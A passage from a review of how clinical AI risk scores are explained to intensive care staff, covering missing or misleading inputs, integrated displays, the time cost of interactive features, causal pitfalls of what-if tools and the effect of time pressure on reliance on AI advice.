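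One odd reading can trigger an alarm. The deterioration score used in the Australian hospitals that Blythe and colleagues studied relies on vital signs from a single set of observations, and clinicians described an unnecessary alert caused by one unusually high breathing rate. A display could flag any reading that differs sharply from the previous ones, but it shouldn't discard the reading, because a sudden real deterioration looks the same at first. Counting the breaths again takes about a minute and usually shows whether the reading was right. Nurses in the study also wanted colleagues to look for simple causes, such as a badly fitted oxygen mask, which produces a real low oxygen reading but is easy to fix.

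Some scoring rules make outliers more influential. The automated SOFA algorithm generally uses the worst value recorded from midnight to midnight, and if two methods measured the same thing, it takes the worse result. This is reasonable for grading how ill someone was that day, but if a live display followed the same rule, a mistaken reading from 02:00 could still be raising the score at 20:00. Printing the time beside the value would let the clinician see that the reading was 18 hours old.

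### Missing inputs that look healthy

A missing value is harder to notice than an odd one, because software often replaces it with something plausible. *Comparative performance of APACHE II, SOFA, and Charlson Comorbidity Index*, a study of patients with sepsis, used sedated patients' coma scores from before intubation, or 15, the best possible score, if there was none. A patient who was in a coma before intubation but had no recorded score would therefore count as fully alert.

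Such rules can work well on average. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* found that treating unmeasured components as normal and carrying earlier values forward predicted deaths better than multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values. One likely reason is that staff test the organs they are worried about, so an untested organ is often healthy. But the same study found that the brain component, which is based on the coma score, was the strongest predictor of death. When the coma score is missing, the software fills in an assumed value for the most important input.

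Barda and colleagues instead gave every input a "missing" category, so the absence of a test could raise or lower the predicted risk. If patients without a certain blood test usually did well, the model might learn to predict a lower risk whenever that test was missing. That would be misleading if the result was missing only because the laboratory was behind.

A contributor chart may not show any of this. An input that the software assumes to be normal often has a small or negative effect on the risk, so it may not appear among the few largest bars. A warning such as "coma score not recorded, assumed normal" needs to appear separately, near the score. To limit the number of warnings, the display could show one only when an abnormal value for the missing input would move the score across the alarm threshold.

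### High blood pressure after a stroke

Sometimes the inputs are correct and complete, but the model compares them with the wrong normal range. Blythe and colleagues give the example of an older patient who has just had an ischemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. Persistently high blood pressure without symptoms is expected for the first 24 to 48 hours. A system that doesn't take the stroke into account will keep raising alarms, and staff may respond by lowering the pressure too fast, which can harm the patient.

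A raw-value table that prints only the general normal range won't expose this error, because the patient's blood pressure is above that range. The clinician needs the diagnosis, the time of the stroke and the range the team expects for this patient. A display could combine them as "High blood pressure expected until Thursday 14:00 (stroke)".

The end time of a change to alarm limits is important. Blythe and colleagues also mention a patient being treated for septic shock, whose blood pressure staff expect to stay low for the next 4 to 8 hours. If someone changed the alarm limits for that patient and forgot to change them back, the system could miss a new fall in pressure the next day. Some clinicians in the study wanted to adjust the limits themselves. A junior doctor described nurses having to call at night about a patient whose systolic pressure was normally 95 and had dropped to 89, below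 the threshold of 90. But three doctors warned against changing the criteria for calling the emergency team just because a patient's alerts had become repetitive.

Normal ranges vary even more among newborns. In *Context-dependent Explainability and Contestability for Trustworthy Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Güzey, Uçar and colleagues (2022) studied models that detect serious infection and bowel disease in preterm infants. Reduced heart rate variability can be an early sign of infection, but healthy preterm infants also have less variability than full-term infants, and it increases as they mature. So the researchers compared each infant with others of similar maturity and the same sex, and used mismatches to identify cases that two models had misclassified. They had data on only 48 infants, half of them ill, which is too few to establish reliable ranges for each group.

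### Treatments and findings the model never received

Treatment can also make a patient's risk look too low. Güzey and colleagues cite a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The asthma patients in its data had gone straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. A doctor who trusted the low score might withhold that treatment. Most clinicians should find "asthma: lowers risk" suspicious on a contributor chart, but they would need to know how the hospital had treated these patients to understand why it appeared.

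A normal blood pressure is much less reassuring in a patient who needs a high dose of a drug to maintain it. If the display shows the pressure without the dose, the clinician may accept a low risk score without realizing that it depends on continuing treatment.

Examination findings can matter more than anything in the model. If a patient has a low score for delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI) but new arm weakness, which the Zurich model can't detect, the team should investigate the weakness without waiting for the score to rise. A display could show the latest examination with its time, such as "Both arms strong, 06:00". If the score rose at 09:00, the clinician would see that the last recorded examination was three hours earlier. For a sedated patient, the entry should read "could not assess", because a clinician could mistake a blank space for a normal result.

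Less specific observations are also useful. Doctors in Blythe and colleagues' study gave more weight to a nurse's concern about a patient than to the deterioration score. Clark and colleagues' participants said it was essential to see the patient from the end of the bed, partly because records capture behavior such as delirium poorly. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia. Twelve said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and that they would weigh it alongside other facts about the patient. Nine wanted information beyond physiological data, such as the patient's history and other illnesses.

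### One screen, grouped by organ

If this information is in a separate record system, every check takes longer. Suppose that opening the record, finding the drug chart and returning to the score takes 30 seconds. On the hypothetical unit with 24 flagged scores a day, that adds 12 minutes a day, which doubles the total time if each check itself takes 30 seconds. A doctor in Clark and colleagues' study said that clicking between pages would be distracting, and a nurse said people get tired of using so many different systems. Doctors in the Australian hospitals also wanted the contributors, vital-sign trends and medications on a single screen.

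Clinicians also miss information when they have to search for it, because they look up only what they already think might matter. Bringing the data together is hard partly because hospitals often store it in several places. Even the automated SOFA algorithm needed data from two systems, an intensive care system and the general health record.

Grouping information by organ system could help staff find it. A doctor in Clark and colleagues' study described counting the problems in each organ system to understand a patient, and suggested a flag such as "this patient is being held up by brain and cardiovascular". Another doctor agreed. They were discussing whether patients were ready to leave intensive care, which is less urgent than responding to an alarm, but the same grouping could work for a risk score. The display would show the coma score, the sedative and the pupils' reaction to light together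 under "brain".

Many nurses in the pediatric study preferred grouping by type of assessment instead, which would put the coma score and the drug in separate lists. Neither study tested which arrangement is faster. A drawback of organ groups is that some drugs would have to appear in more than one. A sedative, for example, may lower both the coma score and the blood pressure.

A screen that shows everything can be too crowded to read quickly. *Improving preparation in the emergency trauma room* describes a dashboard that some physicians found overwhelming at first glance. It mixed medical problems with treatments and used red markings, so physicians couldn't tell whether red meant a problem, such as critical bleeding, or a completed treatment. They asked for problems and treatments to be clearly separated. Half of Rahman and colleagues' participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise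 and optional, and one senior doctor said that information out of context could be "sufficient to make me less certain".

A practical compromise is to show a treatment in the first view only when it could explain one of the main contributors to the score. Sedatives would appear beside a low coma score and steroids beside a high white-cell count, while the full drug list would be one click away. Clinicians would need to list these pairs and keep the list current, because a missing pair would leave a relevant treatment out of the first view.

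### How much time integrated displays save

In a randomized experiment, 20 critical care physicians reviewed the records of intensive care patients who were supposedly bleeding. Each physician used both a standard electronic record and a new interface that selected the most useful data and grouped it by body system.

| Measure | Standard record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Median data points per patient | 1,008 | 102 |
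| Median time for each of four consecutive patients | 145, 125, 129 and 112 seconds | 93, 60, 68 and 54 seconds |
| Median errors per physician | 2 | 0.5 |

The new interface saved about a minute per patient, and physicians made fewer errors with it. If it saved as much on every score in the 24-score unit, staff would gain about 24 minutes a day. But these physicians knew they were looking for evidence about bleeding. A clinician checking a risk score may not know in advance which fact will matter, and an interface that shows a tenth of the data could leave it out. In another experiment, a dashboard for reviewing a whole intensive care unit also reduced time and workload, but there was no significant difference in errors.

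Nurses have also worked faster with integrated displays. In a 2011 experiment described in *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, 16 intensive care nurses had to decide which of two patients needed attention first. They were faster and more accurate with displays that combined information from the monitor and infusion pumps than with a standard monitor and separate pumps. Nine of the nurses still preferred the conventional equipment, and the researchers didn't ask why.

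Evidence from real wards is scarcer. *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies, found that clinicians reported less mental demand and effort with integrated displays than with paper records, but no type of display was clearly better than the others. Only 10% of the studies took place in clinical settings. AWARE, a patient viewer developed at Mayo Clinic, has evidence from actual use. Staff spent less time gathering data before rounds in a trial that introduced it in stages, according to *The Impact of Visualization Dashboards on Quality of Care and Clinician Satisfaction*, a review of 17 articles.

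*Investigating Information Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* (Khairat, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger randomized trial of an intensive care dashboard. The registry entry on Syfrah lists 113 participants, each assigned to review two patient cases in AWARE and two in their usual record system. The researchers measured time, mouse clicks and correct answers, and posted results in May 2026. Participants answered clinical questions, so the trial tests how well they can find facts about a patient, but not whether they would use those facts to reject a wrong risk score.

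## Interactive features and the time they cost

Moving the full drug list one click away keeps the first view short, but a clinician who needs the list then has to open it. Other interactive features also give users the details they want for a patient but take time to use. On the hypothetical unit with 24 flagged scores a day, users may have to spend that time repeatedly.

A static explanation looks the same to everyone who opens the score. An interactive one changes when the user points, clicks or types. The main forms are:

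| Form of interaction | What the user does | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering for values | Points at part of a chart | What was the white-cell count at 14:00? |
| Opening a timeline | Clicks on a contributor | Has creatinine been rising all week? |
| Filtering contributors | Hides, sorts or searches the list | Which laboratory tests raised the score? |
| Comparing similar patients | Chooses a comparison group | What happened to other patients like this one? |
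| Asking a what-if question | Changes an input | What would the score be if creatinine were lower? |

Hovering, opening and filtering only reveal or hide information the system already has, while comparisons and what-if questions produce new results that the clinician has to judge. Users seem to notice this difference. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for image recognition, participants liked overlays and filters, which left the underlying explanation unchanged, but were overwhelmed by features that changed it. Even so, six participants used what-if edits to correct their own misreading of the static explanation.

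### Six seconds to open a timeline

The keystroke-level model, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980, estimates how long a practiced user takes to complete a routine computer task. It adds up standard times for each movement and for brief mental preparation.

In the Zurich prototype, pointing at a row of the heatmap shows how much that blood test contributed to the score, and double-clicking adds a timeline of its raw values. Suppose a clinician wants to know the white-cell count at the moment its row turned pink. With commonly used values for the model, the estimate is:

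| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Move a hand to the mouse | 0.4 |
| Prepare mentally | 1.35 |
| Point at the white-cell row | 1.1 |
| Double-click | 0.4 |
| Prepare mentally | 1.35 |
| Point at the right moment on the new timeline | 1.1 |
| **Total** | **5.7** |

Opening one timeline for each of 24 scores would take a clinician 2.3 minutes a day. Opening three for each score would take about 6.5 minutes, which is slightly less than three times as long because the clinician's hand is already on the mouse after the first.

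Interactive features that require typing are slower to use. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a chat assistant that explains heart disease predictions. The paper's example question asks what the model predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most. It has 79 characters, so at 0.2 seconds per keystroke, the user spends about 16 seconds typing before any answer appears.

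These estimates leave out the time needed to interpret the information that opens. The 1.35 seconds of mental preparation cover the short pause in which a practiced user recalls the next step, but not the time needed to work out whether a rising white-cell count points to delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI), an infection or a course of steroids. Bergomi and colleagues timed two clinicians, who spent an average of 17 seconds reading a Shapley chart, three times as long as the whole sequence above. The 5.7-second total is also close to a minimum because it allows no time for mistakes, interruptions or software delays.

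A study from outside acute care suggests that operating an interactive display can account for only a small part of the time it adds. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, gave clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics an interactive display called AICare. It shows a patient's risk over successive visits, a searchable list of the factors contributing to that risk, and a summary written by a language model. In screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians, the seniors hovered over the risk curve, paged through the list and moved between views more often. If the published averages are per case, as they appear to be, the seniors performed about four more of these actions per patient, which would take about 10 seconds at roughly 2.5 seconds each. But the seniors took 57 seconds longer per case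 than the juniors when using AICare, although the two groups had taken almost the same time without it. The seniors probably spent much of the remaining 47 seconds thinking about what they saw, though with only three juniors, individual habits could also explain the gap.

### Why some clinicians need more detail

A static display has to suit every user and every patient, so one with enough detail for a difficult case will be too crowded for an ordinary one. An interactive display can stay short for ordinary cases and show more detail when the clinician asks for it.

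Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) reported a similar division among intensive care physicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. They observed six care teams, then asked 25 physicians to plan treatment for patients with sepsis using several AI displays. Clinicians saw little use for AI where guidelines already settled the decision, except as confirmation. They were more interested in help with patients who were complex or had failed to improve. When one display highlighted a patient's unusual heart rate, a physician said they would first treat her like anyone else, and would think harder about the heart rate only "as a second pass" if things were not going well.

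Zhu and colleagues found that senior clinicians used the interactive features to test the model's logic, while juniors relied more on the overview to organize their own analysis. Without those features, the seniors would have had fewer ways to test that logic.

Apart from time, the main argument against interactive features is that they may distract clinicians from the patient's data. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people reviewing AI advice about staff rosters. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They liked having explanations, but these did not significantly change how much advice they accepted. Rostering is not a clinical decision, but an elaborate chart could distract clinicians in a similar way, and each additional feature gives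 them more to explore.

People also use optional features inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues interviewed six clinicians whose hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model. Only one knew that the system could show what contributed to each score, because the breakdown was so hard to find in the interface. Even users who can see an explanation may skip it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants missed an attention check inside the explanation. This happened only in trials where the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice, so they had little reason to read further. If clinicians behave the same way, they will open the details mainly when a score surprises them, and will miss errors in scores that match their expectations.

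### Static and interactive explanations compared

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) provide the clearest measurement of the trade-off between understanding and time in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They asked 199 people recruited online to work out how an algorithm made university admission decisions. Some used an interactive interface, where they could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others used a static one, where they could only browse 20 fixed applicants. Half of the versions also included a bar chart of how the applicant's details added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the details the algorithm considered. Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more.

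| Version | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static, without bar chart | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, with bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, without bar chart | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interaction added about two correct answers and 4.75 minutes, but their baseline seems to include the control group. Among the four explanations alone, interaction added about 1.6 correct answers and 4.3 minutes. Either way, the extra time alone would be more than clinicians have for many checks. But the participants had no deadline and earned a bonus for correct answers, so they had good reason to keep exploring. They were also learning how a model behaves in general, which a clinician could do once, in training, rather than for every patient.

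*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) found that lay users understood a model better after asking it questions than after reading a static explanation. Those who asked about specific inputs gained the most.

Studies conflict on whether interactive features help people judge if a particular output is right, which is a different task from understanding the model. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), 18 machine-learning experts judged whether an image classifier had given the correct answer. The interactive version let them direct the model to other parts of the image and see a new prediction, which they did about twice per image. They were right 73.6% of the time with this version and 72.7% with static explanations. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people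 looked for the faulty step in a language model's written reasoning. They found it 85.2% of the time with an interactive diagram and 66.1% with ordinary text. Users of the interactive formats were also somewhat faster on average, though the researchers do not treat that difference as established.

One possible reason for the conflict is that the evidence of an error was in different places. A faulty step was on the screen, where a careful reader could find it, and the diagram made it easier to go through the steps in order. The image experts got more predictions from the same fallible model, which didn't tell them the right answer. Risk scores can have both kinds of error. Opening a timeline could reveal that a laboratory result is two days old, but exploring the model would not reveal arm weakness if the model has no input for it.

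Few studies have tested how much time interactive features take when people with clinical training use them, and the two that come closest, both from 2026, took place outside acute care. Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference in time per case, which averaged 118 seconds with AICare, an interactive AI system, and 113 seconds with a static patient summary. The eight kidney clinicians whose answers the researchers could score were right in 72.5% of cases with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants reported a lower mental workload with AICare. However, the static summary contained no AI prediction, so the study can't isolate the effect of interaction. Several participants found the risk chart cluttered once they had added more than one measurement, and an obstetrician said the view comparing a patient with others was hard to learn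 and better suited to engineers checking the model.

Barbu and colleagues presented the same explanations through a chat assistant and through a dashboard with tabs and sliders, and five people with healthcare backgrounds used both. When asked which input had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat assistant. With the dashboard, all five instead named the input that mattered most across all patients, because the two rankings appeared in neighboring panels. The sample is tiny, and the researchers had excluded five other participants for not completing the task properly. But a clinician could plausibly make the same mistake on a ward, and it would mislead them about their patient. The chat assistant confused one participant, who described the language model behind the chat instead of the model that made the prediction. All three participants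 who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the chat assistant and the dashboard.

### Details on demand in a ventilator display

The usual compromise is to show details on demand. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a Zurich prototype that does this for a planned intensive care system. The system will recommend ventilator settings, such as how much air to deliver with each breath, on a tablet beside the patient. The researchers showed future users 17 kinds of explanation and asked which they wanted, then built a prototype with two levels.

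The first level appears next to the recommendation. It shows how certain the system is, using a traffic light, a percentage and a label, and warns if an input value is highly unusual. A button opens the second level, which has three tabs showing the available inputs, the importance of each, and a simplified rule that approximates how the system reached its recommendation.

Four resident physicians and four intensive care nurses from a German university hospital reviewed the prototype in separate group sessions.

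| Part of the display | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| First level as a whole | Liked it, and wanted it kept simple | Liked it, and considered it sufficient |
| Outlier warning | Did not need the exact value beside it | Wanted the exact value, and a way to correct it |
| Available inputs | Chose the fullest version, with values and times | Chose the shortest version, and mostly doubted that it suited clinical work |
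| Importance of each input | Chose a chart of the top seven inputs | Chose the same chart, but did not expect to use it |
| Simplified rule | Wanted it removed | Did not see it |

The nurses answered the researchers' questions about the importance chart correctly and mostly rated it easy to understand, but they doubted that it suited their work. Jung and colleagues suggest that nurses make frequent, rapid adjustments at the bedside and need something they can act on immediately, while physicians fit the explanation into a broader diagnosis. But the physicians also questioned what they should do differently after seeing which inputs mattered.

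The physicians rejected the simplified rule because it could make users believe they understood a model that the rule only approximated, and one wrote "False security." They considered a version of the importance chart based on the Zurich heatmap useful for research but not for daily work.

A study with eight participants can reveal problems with a prototype, but it can't show how common any opinion is. If nurses in general were evenly divided about the second level, four chosen at random would still all dislike it 1 time in 16 ($0.5^4$). These nurses were not chosen at random, and they heard one another's opinions before rating the explanations. The physicians had helped develop the system, while the nurses were seeing it for the first time, so the difference between the groups may come from familiarity as much as from profession. Nobody used the display for a real or simulated patient,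 and the researchers didn't measure speed or the quality of decisions.

Nurses and physicians differed in the same way in Barda and colleagues' focus groups, which makes the finding more credible. This is still weak evidence for building separate screens, but it is better evidence for Jung and colleagues' rule that nothing necessary should appear only on the second level, because nurses will probably not open it. For example, if an outdated blood result could change the decision, the first level should show how old it is.

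A second level of detail may sometimes be unnecessary. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a team that had assumed clinicians would need methods such as Shapley values. The clinicians did not ask for detailed explanations, and the team concluded that a simple graph of the model's predictions best supported the clinicians' decisions.

### What-if questions and the creatinine problem

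What-if questions are the riskiest form of interaction because a user can operate the feature correctly and still draw a false conclusion. In Bienefeld and colleagues' creatinine example, the DCI score could fall without any change in the patient's risk.

The clinician wants to know the risk after a treatment that changes creatinine. The model estimates the risk among patients who happen to have a certain creatinine level. In the notation of causal inference, these are two different quantities:

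$$P(\text{DCI} \mid do(\text{creatinine} = \text{low})) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{DCI} \mid \text{creatinine} = \text{low})$$

The word *do* means that someone sets the value instead of observing it. In an invented example, creatinine has no effect on DCI, but severe illness raises both.

| Group | Patients with high creatinine | Patients with low creatinine | Risk of DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
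| Severely ill | 80 | 20 | 40% |
| Less ill | 20 | 80 | 10% |

Of the 100 patients with high creatinine, 34 develop DCI (32 of the severely ill and 2 of the others). Of the 100 with low creatinine, 16 do. A model that uses only creatinine would accurately predict risks of 34% and 16% for the two groups. A clinician who changed the input from high to low would see the predicted risk fall by more than half. But if a drug lowered creatinine in all 100 patients with high values, 34 of them would still develop DCI, because they would be just as ill as before.

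A model with more inputs can have the same problem, and changing one input at a time can cause another. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) warns that inputs often move together, as blood pressure and heart rate do. If the user changes only one of them, the score may describe a combination that hardly ever occurs in real patients. Yet the paper also recommends what-if analysis for exploring treatment plans, and quotes an expert who imagines adjusting a patient's drugs and doses to see how blood pressure would respond. That would be sound only if the model had learned the effects of treatment, for example from randomized trials.

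Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with 364 lay people in total. Seeing what-if explanations of an AI system's predictions made participants more likely to regard its inputs as real causes. Telling them that AI systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, weakened this effect. Clinicians know more about what causes disease, so they may be harder to mislead about familiar inputs. They have less knowledge to rely on when an input is unfamiliar as a predictor, such as creatinine for DCI.

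In Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study, two of the displays let physicians ask about treatment directly. A physician selected a plan, such as giving fluids or a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), and saw how often similar past patients who received that plan had died or had later needed a vasopressor. For two of the four test patients, the most favorable option was to give neither fluids nor vasopressors, and many physicians disagreed. That option probably looked favorable because past patients who went without these treatments were less ill to begin with. The software matched patients on their recorded data, but doctors also choose treatments for reasons that the record doesn't capture.

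The physicians could tell that advice was doubtful because these patients plainly needed support. Comparisons that were less obviously doubtful were more persuasive. One physician compared the predicted outcomes for a patient with excess fluid and concluded that "giving diuretics" (drugs that remove fluid) "is the way to go." This may have been the right treatment, but the comparison could not show that it was.

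The displays gave no comparison if fewer than 10 of the 100 most similar patients had received the selected plan. This is a sensible precaution, but it left physicians without a result for some of the plans they most wanted to explore. One physician said the display had the most potential but "just never really provided an answer." When the display gave no comparison, physicians had spent time on a question and learned only that few similar patients had received that plan.

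Zhang and colleagues designed a safer kind of what-if question for SepsisLab, a prototype for diagnosing sepsis. SepsisLab lists the five missing laboratory tests that would most reduce the prediction's uncertainty. The clinician can select one or more, such as lactate, and see how the results might change the score and its range. Ordering a test adds information without changing the patient's condition, so the clinician doesn't need to assume that any input causes sepsis. The new line on the chart is only an estimate until the laboratory reports the real value.

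## How time pressure changes reliance on AI advice

A clinician in a hurry can skip the interactive features but will still see the score. They start thinking about the patient with that number in mind, and their own estimate may end up closer to it than the evidence justifies. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first value they receive and adjust away from it as they consider other facts. Adjusting takes effort, so someone with little time tends to stop early.

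Suppose a display shows a risk of 80% for a patient whose true risk is about 20%. With five minutes, a clinician might notice that steroids explain a high white-cell count, find a normal scan from that morning, and lower their estimate to 30%. With 30 seconds, the same clinician might stop after noticing the steroids and estimate 60%. If the score had been right, stopping early would have saved time and done no harm. Time pressure should therefore make people follow both good and bad advice more closely, so its effect on accuracy depends on how often the advice is right.

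### Pathologists with 10 seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, a figure laboratories need for some genetic tests. They first worked without AI, then two weeks later estimated the same images with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, a countdown gave them 10 seconds each for half of the images. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

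Researchers often measure the influence of advice by its weight. If $I$ is the initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the advice changed nothing, and 1 means that the person adopted it completely. Because the result can fall outside this range, Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

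$$\frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

The two versions agree whenever the final estimate lies between the initial one and the advice.

Time pressure raised the average from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). This is a small change, which in the example above would move the pathologist's final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%. But the average was already high without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of general practitioners estimating cancer risk that found a similar figure, about 0.54.

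Some of the rise may not be due to the AI. A pathologist who ignored it might still say 20% in the first round and 26% two weeks later, just because such estimates vary. With an AI estimate of 40%, the formula would give 6 ÷ (14 + 6) = 0.3. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which would raise the measure even if the AI had no extra influence. The researchers also used a regression to estimate how much the AI's estimate and the participant's own first estimate each contributed to the final answer. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports the anchoring account, although less reliable first estimates could produce the same pattern.

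On average, the AI made the participants more accurate:

| Condition | Average error without AI | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 percentage points | 11.7 percentage points |
| 10-second countdown | 15.3 percentage points | 12.2 percentage points |

The AI helped somewhat more under time pressure, but the difference in benefit could be due to chance. The AI also caused new errors. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been on the correct side of a 25% cut-off moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Half of these cases occurred under time pressure, so time pressure didn't make them more common. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, because the average error was 28 percentage points with it and 19 points without it. That conclusion is tentative because each group had only 19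 cases and the size of the errors varied widely.

Time pressure barely changed participants' confidence. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper, reports an average of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, so a hurried clinician may feel as sure as usual while relying more on the AI. Each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a 0.06 drop in reliance, about as much as time pressure added.

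### Logic puzzles with advice before or after the answer

The pathologists always gave an independent estimate two weeks before they saw the AI's. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had earlier tested whether the timing of advice matters within a single decision. They asked people recruited online to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own treatment rules, and participants had to find the medicine that used the most symptoms. The best medicine earned 1 point, a correct but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its recommendations averaged 0.70 points.

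One group of participants had no AI. A second group saw a recommendation and a short explanation with each puzzle. A third saw them only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mix of all three. Under time pressure, the screen showed a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, plus 20 seconds to reconsider if the advice came afterwards. Participants could go over the limit, but the numbers turned red. Overreliance was the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants gave as their own answer.

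In the first experiment, 159 people worked for four 5-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without the timers. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, each with timers either throughout or not at all. Each pair of numbers in the following table gives the result without timers, then with them.

| Experiment and advice | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
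| 1: No AI | 63 → 41 | 0.58 → 0.59 | – |
| 1: Advice first | 48 → 39 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| 1: Advice after | 65 → 56 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.37 → 0.42 |
| 1: Mixed | 61 → 44 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.59 → 0.65 |
| 2: No AI | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| 2: Advice first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| 2: Advice after | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| 2: Mixed | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

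Swaroop and colleagues expected time pressure to increase overreliance on advice that came first. In their first experiment, overreliance rose from 0.51 to 0.56, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The researchers then found that people who had been through a timed block kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so the blocks without timers included many answers from people who were still hurrying. The second experiment avoided this problem, and overreliance rose from 0.41 to 0.59 (p = 0.008).

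### Why advice was faster when it came first

With timers, participants in the second experiment took 41 seconds per puzzle when the advice came first and 55 seconds when it came after their own answer. Without timers, the times were almost the same (76 and 79 seconds).

A participant who saw the advice first could simply accept the recommended medicine, or check it against the rules, which takes less time than comparing all the medicines. This check can confirm that the medicine works, but not that it is the best choice, so inferior recommendations were easy to accept. A participant who had to answer first couldn't take this shortcut, because they had to solve the puzzle before reading the recommendation and deciding whether to change their answer. Without timers, participants took similar amounts of time in both conditions, which suggests that people mostly took the shortcut when they were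 in a hurry.

Under time pressure, the average score was 0.74 with advice first and 0.76 with advice after, a difference that could be due to chance. Accepting advice quickly lowered scores when the AI was wrong but raised them when it was right. People without AI did much worse under time pressure, with a score of 0.51.

People may differ in ways the averages don't show. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split the mixed group into participants who overrelied more and participants who overrelied less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who overrelied more scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came after. The others did about as well either way and were faster with advice first. Overreliance in the first half of the session predicted overreliance in the second, so software could in principle adapt to each user. Hospital software would first need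 many cases where someone had established that the score was wrong.

### When time pressure has no effect, or the opposite one

Time pressure can reduce reliance on AI advice when people have already given their own answer and are deciding whether to change it. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately limited the time for a first answer and for then weighing the AI's suggestion. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. The effect of limiting time for the first answer differed between the two tasks, spatial reasoning and count estimation.

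Anchoring can also explain this. People anchor on an answer once they have committed to it and need time to move away from it, so time pressure would keep them close to whatever came first, whether it was the AI's advice or their own opinion. Swaroop and colleagues' results don't fit this perfectly, because overreliance on advice that came after the first answer rose slightly under time pressure. But their timers covered both stages, so the effects may have partly cancelled out.

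Other studies also give a mixed picture:

- Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 military cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide on simulated drone attacks. They report that the scenario affected how often participants attacked, but no effect of time pressure. Participants did feel slightly less responsible under time pressure, and less responsible with AI than without it. The attack rate doesn't show how often they agreed with the AI, so this is weak evidence that reliance stayed the same.
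- Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, asked people to accept or reject automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants noticed fewer errors in the advice with 12 seconds than with 25.
- van Rossum (2025), in a master's thesis with 74 participants, found that time pressure made people less averse to poor AI advice but did not increase their reliance on good advice.
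- *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that pressure combined with explanations could make people's use of advice either better or worse.

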